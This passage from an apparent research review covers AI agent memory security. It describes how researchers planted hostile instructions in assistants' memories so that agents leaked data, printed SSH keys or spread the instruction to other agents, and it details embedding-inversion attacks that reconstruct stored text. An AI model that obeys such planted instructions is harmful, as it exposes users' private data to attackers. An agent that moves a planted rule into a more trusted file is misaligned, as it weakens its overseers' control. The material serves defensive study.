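Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Bad Memory*, had less success with Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents of Anthropic and OpenAI. These agents keep their standing instructions in text files in the user's project folder. In early attempts, the researchers could not reliably use instructions in outside text to make an agent overwrite those files. The files may be better protected than chat memories, or the attacks may have been weaker because the researchers didn't optimize them as Pulipaka and colleagues did. For their main experiments, they put the hostile instruction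 into the file themselves. A user could do the same unknowingly by copying someone else's configuration from a public repository.

#### Recall

A saved instruction is harmless until the agent retrieves it. When Pulipaka and colleagues had a model choose the relevant memories, it picked the malicious one for 94% to 98% of related agent tasks and 13% to 18% of unrelated ones. Top-k retrieval by embeddings was much less selective. With *k* = 5 and 40 to 60 memories in the store, it returned the malicious memory for at least 98% of the unrelated tasks too, apparently because instructions about how to work resemble almost any request for work.

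Malicious instructions tend to stay in memory even after the agent moves on to unrelated work. In *MemHarmBench* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), Claude Code read a hostile rule about product rankings and then processed four sessions of unrelated business. With GPT-5 as the model, the number of memory stores containing the rule fell only from 60 to 52 out of 120.

#### Disclosure

Models often don't save a rule telling them to send data out, but they readily follow one that is already in memory. The table gives Pulipaka and colleagues' results for memories of this type. The first column pools results from three attack versions and five defense settings, so its rates are far below those for the best attack without a defense.

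| Model | Saved the rule | Followed it when it was in memory |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 26.1% | 53.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 19.7% | 51.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.1% | 44.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8.7% | 66.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 23.9% | 60.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.3% | 57.8% |

For every model, data exfiltration was one of the two hardest kinds of action to plant, but once planted, it was the kind the model followed most often. This is probably because uploading a file looks like ordinary office work when a stored preference calls for it. The second column counts attempts as well as completed actions, and the later tasks included unrelated ones. For related tasks only, the rates for all types of harmful action combined were between 60% and 89%.

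Multiplying the rates for each stage gives a rough overall risk. For GPT-5.5 with a memory manager and a related later task, it is 0.465 × 0.96 × 0.79, or about 35%. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, it is 0.055 × 0.94 × 0.60, or about 3%. Nearly all of the difference comes from the first stage. These estimates cover every harmful action in the set, not only leaks.

*MemHarmBench* includes a case closer to ordinary office work. A user asks an agent to adopt the conventions in an imported file, which names a destination for copies of records. In a new session without the file, the user asks for a summary of the records. Wang and colleagues tested Claude Code and the open-source agent OpenClaw, each with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The agents stored the rule in 120 of 144 attempts, and in 80.4% of those, averaged over the four combinations, the summary named the attacker's destination. In most cases the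 agent also completed the task without visible irregularities. However, the benchmark scores what the agents wrote, and they did not actually send any copies.

Gadgil and colleagues tried a cruder instruction, which required every new Python file to include code that reads and prints the user's private SSH key (a file that grants access to other computers). They described this code in the instruction as a license audit. Claude Haiku 4.5 complied in 8 of 10 trials and GPT-5.2 in 3, while Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 never did. The code only displayed the key, so an attacker would still have needed a way to collect it.

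In a second experiment, Haiku's rate rose from 6 in 10 in the first session to 10 in 10 in a later one, because it found its own earlier file containing the code and treated it as the project's normal style. Opus refused in all ten trials but never removed the rule, whereas GPT-5.2 always did. Leaving the rule in place is risky if the user later switches to a cheaper model, which may obey it.

A saved instruction can also spread between agents. In *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), an agent saves an instruction to send every document it writes through an outside service, which inserts the attack again and returns the document. When a colleague's agent reads the document, it may save the same instruction. In larger simulations with GPT-5.6 Luna, the attack reached 60% to 80% of the agents. The researchers don't class this as exfiltration, since the agent gets its document back, but whoever runs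 the service receives every document.

### Defenses at three points

#### Saving only what the user asks for

If the assistant saved memories only at the user's request, the café's page could not write one. The easy way to attempt this is to put the rule in the prompt. In Pulipaka and colleagues' tests, a plain version of the rule did little, and GPT-5.5 still saved 82.5% of the memories aimed at agent actions. A version optimized by a search procedure cut the rate to 2.5% or less for every model, and the models still saved what users asked them to. When the researchers adapted the attack to this defense, the rate stayed at zero for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but rose from 2% to 7% for GPT-5.5 and from 2.5% to 37.5% for Kimi K2.6.

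Software could enforce the rule more strictly by unlocking the memory tool only after a request in the user's own message. But nearly all the memories in Dash and colleagues' sample were unprompted, so an assistant under this rule would remember very little unless its user got into the habit of asking.

Even then, a user can ask for the wrong thing. In *MemHarmBench*, the user tells the agent to adopt the conventions in a file, and one of them is the attacker's. Showing her the exact text before saving it would help if she reads it and the destination looks wrong to her. The rule also doesn't restrain other software. Gadgil and colleagues describe a Cisco demonstration in which a malicious software package changed Claude Code's memory files directly, affecting every project on the computer. Anthropic blocked that route in version 2.1.50.

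#### Recording where each memory came from

A memory's *provenance* is a record of its source, such as the user's own message or a particular web page. If an operator discovers that a page is hostile, they can use provenance to find and delete every memory that came from it. Software can also treat memories differently depending on their source. Gadgil and colleagues propose tiers in which low-trust memories may supply facts but can't override safety rules. The assistant could then remember the café's opening hours from its page but ignore the page's instruction about where schedules should go. Gadgil and colleagues also propose explicit review of any change to important instruction files.

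Neither they nor Pulipaka and colleagues tested this, and labels are easy to lose. The memory manager that saved a false claim from the assistant's answer would record the assistant as its source, unless the document's label was carried into the answer. Agents also move text between files. When Gadgil and colleagues edited a preferences file to include an instruction to install an outdated software package, GPT-5.2 didn't install it but copied the requirement into the project's main instruction file, where agents would treat it as more trustworthy in later sessions.

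The software also has to enforce the label, because models don't reliably follow it. Wang and colleagues gave some hostile rules a scope field that didn't match the record in question. The mismatch lowered the share of rules that agents kept by 20 percentage points, but agents still followed the mismatched rules they kept in more than 60% of cases.

#### Restricting which memories a tool may receive

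The last place to stop a leak is the tool call. *Isolated but Exposed* proposes that platforms classify records by sensitivity and give each tool only the records it is authorized to receive. A weather tool could get the user's city but not their appointments. Ordinary software would enforce this limit. Defenses that depend on a model's judgment were only partly effective against SPORE. Filtering tool replies for injected commands lowered extraction from 80% to 54%, and telling the agent not to transmit private data lowered it to 32.5%.

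The researchers didn't test their proposal, and it would work best for tools that need few kinds of data. Even then, a clinic's booking tool needs health information, so a malicious one could still collect all the health records. E-mail and file-upload tools may need almost any data, and these are the tools a saved instruction would use. The check must also recognize a record after the model has reworded it or combined it with others into a conclusion that no single record contains. Blocking calls to unknown servers would stop some of these leaks, and *Share-Borne AI Virus* acknowledges that strict outbound controls would disable its main attack.

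Designers could also stop SPORE one step earlier by searching memory only with the user's own words. A tool's reply would then no longer affect which records enter the prompt, though the tool could still request those already there. This would make the assistant less helpful. If the user asks it to book whichever concert suits her and the ticket tool returns one on 12 May, the reply would no longer trigger a search for her appointments, so the assistant would have to initiate that check itself.

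## Reconstructing text from stored embeddings

Unlike the attacks described so far, embedding inversion needs only stolen embeddings, not a running agent. If the database keeps each record's text next to its embedding, the thief can read the text directly. But some operators store the two separately. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023) describes an arrangement in which a company sends only embeddings to a hosted vector database and keeps the texts itself. The database returns the number of the matching record, and the company uses it to look up the text. A service can also pass embeddings between its parts, or cache them, without their texts.

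*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of agent security, lists embedding inversion among the threats to agents' long-term memory, though many people have assumed that a thief could do nothing with stored embeddings.

### Why an embedding is not a one-way hash

Websites usually store a password as a *hash*, the output of a function that nobody knows how to run backward. An embedding is a row of numbers with no readable text in it either, but it gives more help to someone guessing the original. Text close to the original usually produces a similar embedding, whereas a nearly correct password produces an unrelated hash.

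Changing one letter of a text changes its hash completely, so someone guessing the text behind a hash learns only whether the entire guess is right. If the hidden text is "The user has a cardiology appointment on 12 May at 9:30", a guess that differs only in giving the time as 9:00 looks no closer than an unrelated text.

Encoders have to do the opposite, because search depends on similar texts having similar embeddings. An attacker with a stolen embedding *e* can embed his own guess and compare the two. The recipe gets a low score, a dental appointment a higher one, and a cardiology appointment with the wrong time a higher one still. He can keep changes that raise the score and drop those that lower it. With an encoder *E*, he is looking for the text *x* that satisfies

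$$\hat{x} = \arg\max_{x} \, \cos\big(E(x),\, e\big)$$

An attacker can't try every text, because a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens allows about 10<sup>143</sup> texts of 32 tokens. The attacker needs good first guesses and a way to use the score to improve them.

Two different texts could in principle have the same embedding, so even a perfect score would leave some doubt about which text was stored. Morris and colleagues found no sign that this causes problems in practice.

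### From hints about the author to whole sentences

Early attacks recovered facts about a text rather than the text itself. In *Privacy-preserving Neural Representations of Text*, Coavoux, Narayan and Cohen (2018) considered a phone that turns a message into numbers and sends only those to a server. An eavesdropper's classifier, given the numbers for blog posts, guessed the author's gender correctly 63.9% of the time and which of two age groups the author belonged to 55.8% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. *Privacy Risks of General-Purpose Language Models* (2020) reported that an attacker could identify the site of a disease from embeddings of patients' descriptions with about 75% accuracy.

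Song and Raghunathan (2020), in *Information Leakage in Embedding Models*, recovered roughly 50% to 70% of a sentence's words from its embedding. They could also identify the sentence's author from among hundreds, given 10 to 50 labeled sentences from each.

However, their attack didn't recover the order of the words. Li, Xu and Song (2023), in *Sentence Embedding Leaks More Information than You Expect*, point out that the words "Alice", "likes" and "Bob" don't show who likes whom. They also found that the older methods mostly recovered common words such as "the" and "to". They trained a language model, GPT-2, to write out the whole sentence from the embedding, one word at a time. On casual conversations, this recovered between 28% and 56% of the named entities (such as people, places and dates), depending on the encoder, while the older methods recovered less than 1%.

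The new sentences were fluent but often wrong in the details. One hidden question was about Fresno's population. The attack usually produced a question about a city's population in 2010, but in 7 of 10 attempts it didn't name Fresno. The model wrote its sentence once, without the check against the embedding that Morris and colleagues added.

### How vec2text works

Their attack, vec2text, uses two language models. The *inverter* writes a first guess from the stolen embedding alone. The *corrector* then receives the stolen embedding, the embedding of the guess, the difference between them and the guess itself, and writes a better version. If *I* is the inverter and *C* the corrector, the guesses are

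$$x^{(0)} = I(e), \qquad x^{(t+1)} = C\Big(e,\; E(x^{(t)}),\; e - E(x^{(t)}),\; x^{(t)}\Big)$$

As a procedure:

1. The inverter writes a guess from *e*.
2. The attacker sends the guess to the encoder and gets its embedding.
3. If this embedding equals *e*, or the score has stopped improving, he stops.
4. Otherwise the corrector writes a new guess, and he returns to step 2.

Suppose the stolen embedding of the cardiology appointment is (0.8, 0.6). The inverter guesses "The user has a dental appointment on 12 May", and the encoder returns (0.6, 0.8). The cosine is 0.96, and the difference is (0.2, −0.2). In training, the corrector has seen many examples where a difference in this direction meant that the text should be less about teeth and more about hearts, so it replaces "dental" with "cardiology". The new guess has the embedding (0.78, 0.63), and the cosine rises above 0.99. A small difference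 remains because the time is still missing, and the next round may add it. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, so one difference can point to several corrections at once.

Morris and colleagues show a real case, a sentence about the German artist Nabo Gass. The table lists what each guess contained.

| Guess | Date of birth | Place of birth | Occupation | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 August 1974 | Erlangen | Artist | 0.85 |
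| 2 | 18 August 1954 | Egeland | Painter and glass artist | 0.99 |
| 3 | 25 August 1954 | Ebingen | Painter and glass artist | 0.99 |
| 4 | 25 August, 1954 | Ebingen | Painter and glass artist | 1.00 |

The third guess had every fact right and lacked only a comma.

The attack depends on the repeated checks. In one comparison, 50 rounds of correction recovered 52% of texts exactly, while a corrector that was not given the embeddings of its own guesses recovered 4%. The first guess hardly matters. Vec2text still recovered about half the texts within 20 rounds when it started from random tokens or from the word "the" repeated 32 times.

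An attacker can also follow several guesses at once. If he keeps eight, and the corrector produces eight new versions of each, he has 64 candidates and keeps the eight whose embeddings lie closest to *e*. This method, called *beam search*, stops one bad correction from ruining the result. In the main test, it raised the share of exactly recovered texts from 41% to 92%.

#### What the attacker needs

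To use Vec2text, an attacker needs the stolen embedding, the ability to query the same encoder, and a large set of texts paired with their embeddings for training. The attacker doesn't need to know how the encoder works. If the encoder is a commercial service, anyone with an account can query it and make the training pairs from public text. Morris and colleagues calculated that embedding five million 70-token passages would cost $35 at 2023 prices. Newer attacks work without the pairs or without access to the encoder.

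The attacker also has to know which encoder the victim used. The length of the stolen embedding gives him a clue, since different encoders often produce embeddings of different lengths. Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte (2026), in *Embedding Inference Attack*, showed that an outsider can identify a search system's encoder from a set of candidates by sending the system unusual queries and noting which documents it returns. Their method requires the attacker to have the same documents as the system, which works for a public collection but not for a stranger's private memories. He might get around this by opening his own account with the same assistant and filling it with texts he has chosen.

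### What the original experiments recovered

In the best-known result of 2023, vec2text recovered 92% of 32-token Wikipedia passages exactly from embeddings made with GTR-base, an open model. Its inverter and corrector had trained on other Wikipedia passages. For passages from web pages encoded with text-embedding-ada-002, OpenAI's encoder at the time, the figure was 60.9%.

Longer passages were much harder to recover exactly. When the web passages averaged 81 tokens, exact recovery with OpenAI's encoder fell to 8%. Most of the words were still recovered, with a *token F1* (a measure of the overlap between the words in the guess and those in the original) of 84 out of 100. *Rep2Text* (2025) found a similar pattern when reconstructing text from a language model's internal state, which is a different kind of vector. At 256 tokens, the reconstructions lost most of the exact wording but usually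 kept the topic.

Many memory records are short. The sentence about the cardiology appointment has 11 words, and 32 tokens of English is usually more than 20 words. Extracted facts are therefore about the length at which inversion works best. Saved conversations are longer, unless the software splits them into small pieces before embedding them.

Morris and colleagues also tested hospital notes from MIMIC-III, the intensive care database. The public notes have no real names, so they used a version to which other researchers had added invented ones. They cut each note to 32 tokens and kept only notes with at least one name. Vec2text recovered 26% of the notes exactly, but 89% of the full names. Some of its errors were small, such as "Arpson" for "Arntson".

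### A second team repeats the experiments

Seputis, Li and colleagues (2025) checked this result in *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, using the models that Morris and colleagues had published. They exactly recovered 94% of the 32-token Wikipedia passages, compared with 92% in the original study, and 8.1% of the 81-token web passages, compared with 8.0%.

The second team recovered 4.8% of 32-token web passages embedded with OpenAI's encoder, compared with 60.9% in the original paper, but they used a different attack model. Morris and colleagues had never released the one they trained for this length, so the second team had to use one trained on texts of up to 128 tokens.

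The accident led them to vary the length systematically. Each attack model did best on texts about as long as those it had trained on. An attacker who wants short memory records can easily train on short texts, so an operator can't count on a mismatch in length to protect its store.

On unfamiliar kinds of text, the second team matched the original scores for some collections but fell well short for others. On one set of short news texts, it got a *BLEU* score of 58 instead of 81. BLEU measures how many short runs of words two texts share, on a scale from 0 to 100. The team suspects that the original experiments used several versions of the attack model. Some of those tests also included as few as 90 texts. The 92% for Wikipedia looks solid, but the scores for unfamiliar text are less so.

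#### Passwords

The second team also tested vec2text on passwords from a 2015 leak, 1,000 at each of three levels of strength. It recovered 36% of the easy passwords, 22% of the medium ones and 4% of the hard ones from OpenAI embeddings, even though it had not been trained on passwords and a password often has no meaning for an encoder to represent. It recovered none from GTR-base embeddings.

The 4% is still too high for a store that holds many passwords. A thief can also test each reconstruction by embedding it, which lets him rule out some wrong guesses without entering them on the login page and risking a lockout.

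#### Noise and rounding

Two simple changes to the embeddings made vec2text much worse at reconstructing text. One was adding a small random number to each entry. In the original experiments, noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 cut BLEU from 80 to 10 but hardly affected search. Ten times as much noise made search useless. Seputis and colleagues saw the same trend.

The other change is to round each entry to one of 256 values, which doesn't require choosing a noise level. Search quality barely changed in the tests. BLEU fell from 59 to 19 on a collection of arguments, but only from 36 to 27 on short questions from the website Quora.

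In both cases, the attack model had been trained on unaltered embeddings. An attacker who expects noise can train on noisy embeddings instead. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) did this in *Denoising-Aware Inversion*, and their attack's BLEU score on noisy embeddings was about two and a half times that of ordinary vec2text.

### Newer commercial encoders

In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) trained vec2text against two newer encoders, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and Mistral's mistral-embed, and against GTR-base for comparison. They tested the attack on five kinds of text, with 800 examples of each. Each example was 60 to 80 characters long, about the length of a one-sentence memory. The table shows the share of examples that the attack recovered exactly, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces.

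| Kind of text | GTR-base | mistral-embed | text-embedding-3-small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 14.8% | 31.6% | 47.4% |
| General instructions | 11.1% | 18.5% | 24.5% |
| Paraphrased instructions | 8.1% | 12.6% | 19.8% |
| Wikipedia passages | 9.0% | 9.9% | 14.4% |
| Short pieces of code | 6.0% | 7.0% | 9.8% |

The instructions are things people might ask a chatbot, such as how to manage a remote team. For the third row, a language model reworded each general instruction, and the attack had to recover the new wording.

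The drop from 92% to 14.8% for GTR-base doesn't show progress in security, since the encoder is the same. Elaasar and Lopes allowed at most five rounds of correction and used no beam search, while the original result took 50 rounds with beam search. They had also trained on passages of up to 128 tokens, far longer than the texts of 60 to 80 characters, which probably hurt the attack too, given what Seputis and colleagues found about length. Elaasar and Lopes say their figures aren't an upper bound, and a patient attacker could expect to do better than 47.4%.

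#### The cost of the attack

For OpenAI's encoder, the inverter took about 13 hours to train and the corrector about 48, on five professional graphics cards. A small company could rent the roughly 300 card-hours this required. An attacker has to train the two models only once per encoder and can then use them on anyone's embeddings from that encoder.

Running the attack takes comparatively little computing time. A batch of 800 texts took around 55 minutes on one card, or about four seconds per text. At that speed, a thief would need about five days to reconstruct 100,000 records. He could divide the work among several cards or start with the records of one person who interests him.

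#### What the comparison doesn't settle

Elaasar and Lopes warn against using the table to rank the encoders, which might lead an operator to switch from OpenAI's encoder to GTR-base. They trained one attack per encoder, once, and a different attack might reverse the order. Nobody knows how much the rates would change if they trained the models again. That is a bigger worry than sampling error, which with 800 texts is about 3.5 percentage points either way for the 47.4%, far less than the gap between the encoders. The attacks also may not have been equally good, because the versions they selected came from very different points in training, after 34,194 steps for the GTR-base inverter and 136,772 for the OpenAI one.

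No one knows yet why OpenAI's encoder gave the highest rates. The reason may be that it produces 1,536 numbers per text, which leaves more room for detail than GTR-base's 768. But the encoders differ in many other ways, so a fair test of this would shorten one encoder's output and repeat the attack.

Elaasar and Lopes found the texts behind the health figure by searching a collection of instructions for words such as "symptom" and "doctor". Many such questions follow a stock pattern, which makes them easier to guess. The texts are not patient records, so the results don't show how often the attack would recover a diagnosis from one. A memory such as "The user has a cardiology appointment on 12 May at 9:30" also follows a stock pattern, but its date and time are harder to predict. None of these experiments used the contents of a real memory store.

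### What the scores say about harm

An exact match means the attacker has the whole text, but a failure to match is harder to interpret because the reconstruction may still convey much of the content. In an example from Elaasar and Lopes, the original asks about early warning signs of type 2 diabetes in adults, and the reconstruction asks about the symptoms of type 2 diabetes and how to treat it. This counts as a failure, although it reveals which disease the user had asked about. Adding the word "some" to an otherwise perfect reconstruction also counts as a failure.

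Scores for overlapping words avoid this problem but have another. Take two reconstructions of the cardiology record:

| Reconstruction | Words shared with the original | Token F1 | Reveals the heart condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user has a dental appointment on 12 May at 9:30 | 10 of 11 | 0.91 | No |
| On 12 May she sees her heart specialist | 3 of 11 | 0.32 | Yes |

The dental version scores nearly three times as high, but the other one is the harmful one. This happens in real experiments too. On casual conversations, one of the older attacks that Li and colleagues tested had a token F1 of 36 to 41 out of 100 but recovered at most 0.15% of the named entities. It mostly recovered words that appear in every conversation.

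*BERTScore* uses another language model to compare meanings instead of exact words. In its usual form, it often gives unrelated English sentences more than 80 out of 100. In Elaasar and Lopes' experiment, it was above 87 for every kind of prose and every encoder. A score of 87 is therefore weaker evidence of a close match than it appears, but the 97.9 for health-related instructions with OpenAI's encoder does indicate one.

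The most useful measure is how many sensitive details an attack recovers, which Morris and colleagues reported for names in the hospital notes. Their attack recovered nearly nine in ten full names, so the 26% exact-match rate alone would understate how many patients were exposed. For an agent's memory store, researchers would have to count diagnoses, employers, addresses and dates. Elaasar and Lopes didn't do this, so an operator can't use their study to estimate how many users a theft would expose.

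#### What comes from the embedding and what from guessing

Some of what an attack gets right from a stolen embedding may be guesswork, because a language model can write a plausible health question without one. *Information Leakage of Sentence Embeddings via Generative Embedding Inversion Attacks* (2025) separates guesses from leaked information by hiding part of a sentence and measuring how likely the attacker's model is to fill in the original words rather than similar ones. If the original words become more likely once the model also has the embedding, the embedding must have leaked information.

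Elaasar and Lopes ran no test of this kind, so guesswork may account for part of their 47.4%, but it can't explain the older results. When Li and colleagues gave GPT-2 the earlier conversation and the first word of the next sentence but no embedding, its output contained 23% of the original words. With the embedding, their attack recovered 60% to 72%. Guesswork also can't explain how vec2text recovered invented names in hospital notes.

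A fluent reconstruction can also mislead the thief. He doesn't have the original text, so he can judge his result only by its cosine similarity to the stolen embedding. That score can be very high even when an important detail is wrong. The second guess about Nabo Gass scored 0.99 with the wrong birthday and town. A thief who stops at such a guess may act on a false date or believe the victim has an illness she doesn't have.

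## Inversion with less access, and ways to protect stored vectors

Newer inversion attacks need less access than vec2text, which depends on training pairs and on repeated queries to the victim's encoder. Keeping the encoder private or limiting queries may therefore not prevent inversion, though most of the newer attacks also recover less of the text.

*ALGEN* (Chen, Xu and Bjerva, 2025) reduced the number of training pairs needed to 1,000 or fewer. ZSInvert (2025) and *Zero2Text* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026) need no pairs, but the attacker must be able to query the encoder. The vec2vec attack, from *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), requires the least access. It works on a set of embeddings from an encoder that the attacker cannot identify or query.

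| Attack | What the attacker needs besides a stolen embedding | Queries to the victim's encoder |
|---|---|---|
| vec2text | Millions of texts with their embeddings | Yes |
| ALGEN | Up to 1,000 texts with their embeddings | Not if the pairs have leaked |
| ZSInvert | A general language model | Yes |
| Zero2Text | A general language model and an encoder of his own | Yes |
| vec2vec | Tens of thousands more stolen embeddings and an encoder of his own | No |

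ZSInvert and Zero2Text skip the days of training that vec2text requires for each encoder. As Raelijohn and colleagues describe it, ZSInvert has a language model write a rough candidate, then repeatedly paraphrase and correct it, keeping the versions whose embeddings lie closest to the stolen one. Zero2Text also learns during the attack, using the encoder's replies to update a linear map between the attacker's own encoder and the victim's. It uses that map to score and select candidates. Switching to a new encoder that nobody has yet trained an attack for therefore gives an operator little protection.

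### ALGEN: a map from a few leaked pairs

ALGEN separates the slow part of the attack from the part that depends on the victim. The attacker first trains a decoder to turn embeddings from their own encoder back into text. Chen and colleagues did this in three hours on one graphics card, using 150,000 public texts.

Next he needs some texts whose embeddings from the victim's encoder he knows. He embeds the same texts with his own encoder and looks for the matrix *W* that best turns the victim's embeddings into his. If the rows of *E<sub>V</sub>* are the victim's embeddings and the rows of *E<sub>A</sub>* are his own, the solution is

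$$W = \arg\min_{W} \sum_i \lVert e^A_i - e^V_i W \rVert^2 = E_V^{+} E_A$$

where the plus sign marks the pseudoinverse, a standard substitute for the inverse of a matrix that has none. He then multiplies each stolen embedding by *W* and gives the result to his decoder.

Suppose the victim's encoder places a sentence about soup at (1, 0) and one about trains at (0, 1), while the attacker's encoder places them at (0, 1) and (−1, 0). The map from the victim's embeddings to the attacker's is then a quarter turn counterclockwise. It moves the stolen embedding of the cardiology appointment from (0.8, 0.6) to (−0.6, 0.8), which the attacker's decoder can turn back into text even though neither leaked sentence was about medicine.

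A thief who had an account with the service might find such pairs in the stolen database, because he knows the text of his own records.

Chen and colleagues measured the results with *ROUGE-L*, which scores two texts by the longest sequence of words they share in the same order, here on a scale from 0 to 100. With 1,000 pairs, ALGEN scored between 38 and 46 on six encoders, including 41 on two from OpenAI. Vec2text, trained on the same 1,000 pairs, scored below 20. ALGEN's decoder scored only 54 even on embeddings from the attacker's own encoder, so a better decoder would probably improve the attack.

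The paper also claims a partly successful attack with a single pair, but the claim is weak because the attack scored about 10 and random vectors scored 7. With one pair, the formula maps every stolen embedding to a multiple of the same vector, so the decoder has almost no information to distinguish a cardiology appointment from a recipe. With 30 pairs, the score passed 20.

Even with 1,000 pairs, the details are unreliable. One reconstruction repeated a notice about TripAdvisor reviews almost word for word, but another changed flights from Hermosillo to flights from Las Vegas. For names, dates and other entities, the F1 score was between 20 and 24 out of 100. When the hidden texts came from a different collection than the decoder's training texts, ROUGE-L fell to between 15 and 22.

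### vec2vec: a map from no pairs at all

Two encoders give the same sentence quite different numbers, but sentences that are close together in one tend to be close together in the other. In both, the cardiology appointment lies near the physiotherapy session and far from the recipe. With enough records, there may be only one way to match one encoder's pattern of distances to the other's, much as a street map without names can be matched to a labeled map of the same city.

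Vec2vec looks for that fit with neural networks. An input adapter *A*<sub>1</sub> takes an embedding from the unknown encoder into a shared space, a common network *T* processes it, and an output adapter *B*<sub>2</sub> produces an embedding in the style of an encoder the attacker knows:

$$F_1(e) = B_2\big(T(A_1(e))\big)$$

Training enforces three main conditions. A second network must be unable to tell translated embeddings from real ones, an embedding translated there and back must match the original, and translation must preserve the similarities between records. When Jha and colleagues dropped the similarity condition for one pair of encoders, the share of correct matches fell from 91% to zero.

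#### How well the translations match

The researchers trained each translator on two non-overlapping sets of a million short passages. They then translated new embeddings and checked whether the nearest of 8,192 real embeddings belonged to the same text. It did for 82% to 100% of texts, depending on the encoders. The average cosine similarity between a translation and its target was between 0.74 and 0.92.

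Six of the 20 combinations are poor tests because the encoders share a base model and their embeddings matched at least 99% of the time without translation. For the other 14, the match rate with translation was also 82% to 100%, compared with about 0% without it.

Those passages all came from Natural Questions, a collection of search queries and Wikipedia answers. On hospital records, the translators for the 14 harder combinations found the right match in 1% to 60% of cases.

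#### What the translated embeddings revealed

Jha and colleagues looked for diagnoses by comparing each translated hospital record with 2,673 disease descriptions and taking the ten closest. When the encoders had different base models, at least one of the ten was correct for 9% to 36% of records, compared with 3% to 20% for untranslated embeddings and 76% to 100% for embeddings from the right encoder. So vec2vec extracts medical information from an unknown encoder's output, but a thief who relied on any one diagnosis would usually be wrong.

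The researchers also applied a ready-made inversion method to the translated vectors of 50 e-mails from the energy company Enron. With the best combination of encoders, GPT-4o judged that the reconstructions revealed something about 80% of the e-mails. A reconstruction could count even if it revealed very little. From a message about an expense report awaiting approval, the attack produced a phrase about an upcoming expense statement, which gives away the subject but not the amount or the employee.

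The hospital test also differs from a real theft. The translators were trained on encyclopedic text on both sides, whereas a thief would have to train on the stolen hospital records and whatever text he has. His results could be better, because he would train on the right kind of record, or worse, because the two collections would not resemble each other.

#### How many embeddings it takes

For one pair of encoders, 81% of matches were correct with 50,000 embeddings from the unknown encoder, but only 1% were correct with 10,000. *mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025) matched or exceeded the alignment of Jha and colleagues' original method, using about 60,000 embeddings and an ordinary processor. It is also more stable than the original, which required choosing the best of several training attempts.

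One person's memories are far too few to supply 50,000 embeddings. The ChatGPT users in Dash and colleagues' study had about 32 saved entries each, so reaching that number would take the memories of roughly 1,600 people. A hosted store for a popular assistant easily holds more than that.

### Finding out which encoder made the embeddings

Vec2vec's results are rough enough that a thief would much rather know the encoder and query it. The Embedding Inference Attack, which Raelijohn and colleagues published in July 2026, can supply the name if the attacker has his own copy of the system's documents. For each query, he compares the system's results, *S<sub>v</sub>*, with those of each candidate encoder, *S<sub>c</sub>*, using the Jaccard index:

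$$J = \frac{|S_v \cap S_c|}{|S_v \cup S_c|}$$

If the systems are otherwise the same, the right encoder always scores a *J* of 1. If the system returns documents A, B and C and a candidate encoder returns A, B and D, they share two of four documents, so *J* is 0.5 and the attacker can rule the candidate out.

The researchers tested 13 open encoders. With three documents per search, 1,249 of 7,433 ordinary questions each ruled out every wrong candidate, and with five documents, 4,547 did. All 11 random strings they tried worked too. The method requires the right encoder to be among the candidates, so an encoder that a company trained itself is harder to identify.

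Refusing to return weak matches makes the attack harder. With a minimum similarity of 0.6, only 194 of the questions still worked at three documents per search. For the encoder LaBSE, though, the same minimum cut recall (the share of relevant documents found among the first 1,000 results) from 54% to 2%. The encoder e5-large-v2 lost no recall even at a minimum of 0.75, but that is because nearly all its scores are higher, so the rule would offer little protection.

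Hiding the retrieved records from users also deprives an attacker of evidence, but it prevents honest users from checking where an answer came from. Neither measure helps if the attacker has stolen the embeddings and knows the text behind one of them, because he can embed that text with each candidate model and see which result matches.

### Does anyone need to invert a stolen embedding?

Many vector databases store text beside its embedding, and an intruder who finds both has no need to invert anything. On this view, inversion is mostly a laboratory problem, and an operator would do better to spend money on access rules than on disguising embeddings. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a review of attacks and defenses, reports that attacks on single embeddings have become less effective as retrieval systems have grown more complex. It also describes newer attacks that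 combine several related results, so complexity is not a dependable defense.

Inversion is a serious risk because some copies of embeddings are stored without their text, such as those in caches. Elaasar and Lopes also point to organizations that keep only embeddings to hold less personal data. Someone who thinks embeddings are harmless numbers may write them to a log or send them to a contractor. Some embeddings remain after the text is gone. *Ghost Vectors* (2026) reconstructed text from embeddings that a database had marked as deleted but not erased.

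Whether protecting embeddings helps depends on how the operator stores the text. If an assistant's database holds text and embeddings together, an intruder who can read both can read the text directly, and none of the defenses below would prevent that. If the operator encrypts the text with a key that the database host doesn't have, the embeddings become the weak point, because the host needs them in a searchable form. In both cases, it makes sense to give embeddings the same access rules and deletion dates as the text they came from, which doesn't reduce search quality.

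### Protecting the embeddings

#### Added noise

A little noise disrupts vec2text but hardly affects search, as Morris and colleagues found, because the search uses only one number per record, the product of the query *q* and the embedding *e*. With noise *n* added to the embedding, that number becomes

$$q \cdot (e + n) = q \cdot e + q \cdot n$$

If every entry of *n* is random with standard deviation σ, the error *q* · *n* also has standard deviation σ, because *q* has length 1. With σ = 0.01, most scores shift by less than 0.02, which seldom changes the order of the results. The whole embedding moves much further, by about σ√*d* for *d* entries, or 0.28 for the 768 entries of GTR-base. Vec2text uses the whole embedding, so the noise affects it more.

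*Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (Feng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) measured both effects on a collection of scientific abstracts. It used *NDCG*, which measures search quality and gives more credit for relevant results near the top, and *ROUGE-1*, which counts shared words regardless of order. Both are reported here on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Noise (σ) | Search quality (NDCG) | Words recovered by vec2text (ROUGE-1) |
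|---|---|---|
| None | 24.3 | 94 |
| 0.001 | 24.2 | 85 |
| 0.01 | 23.0 | 36 |
| 0.02 | 20.6 | 22 |

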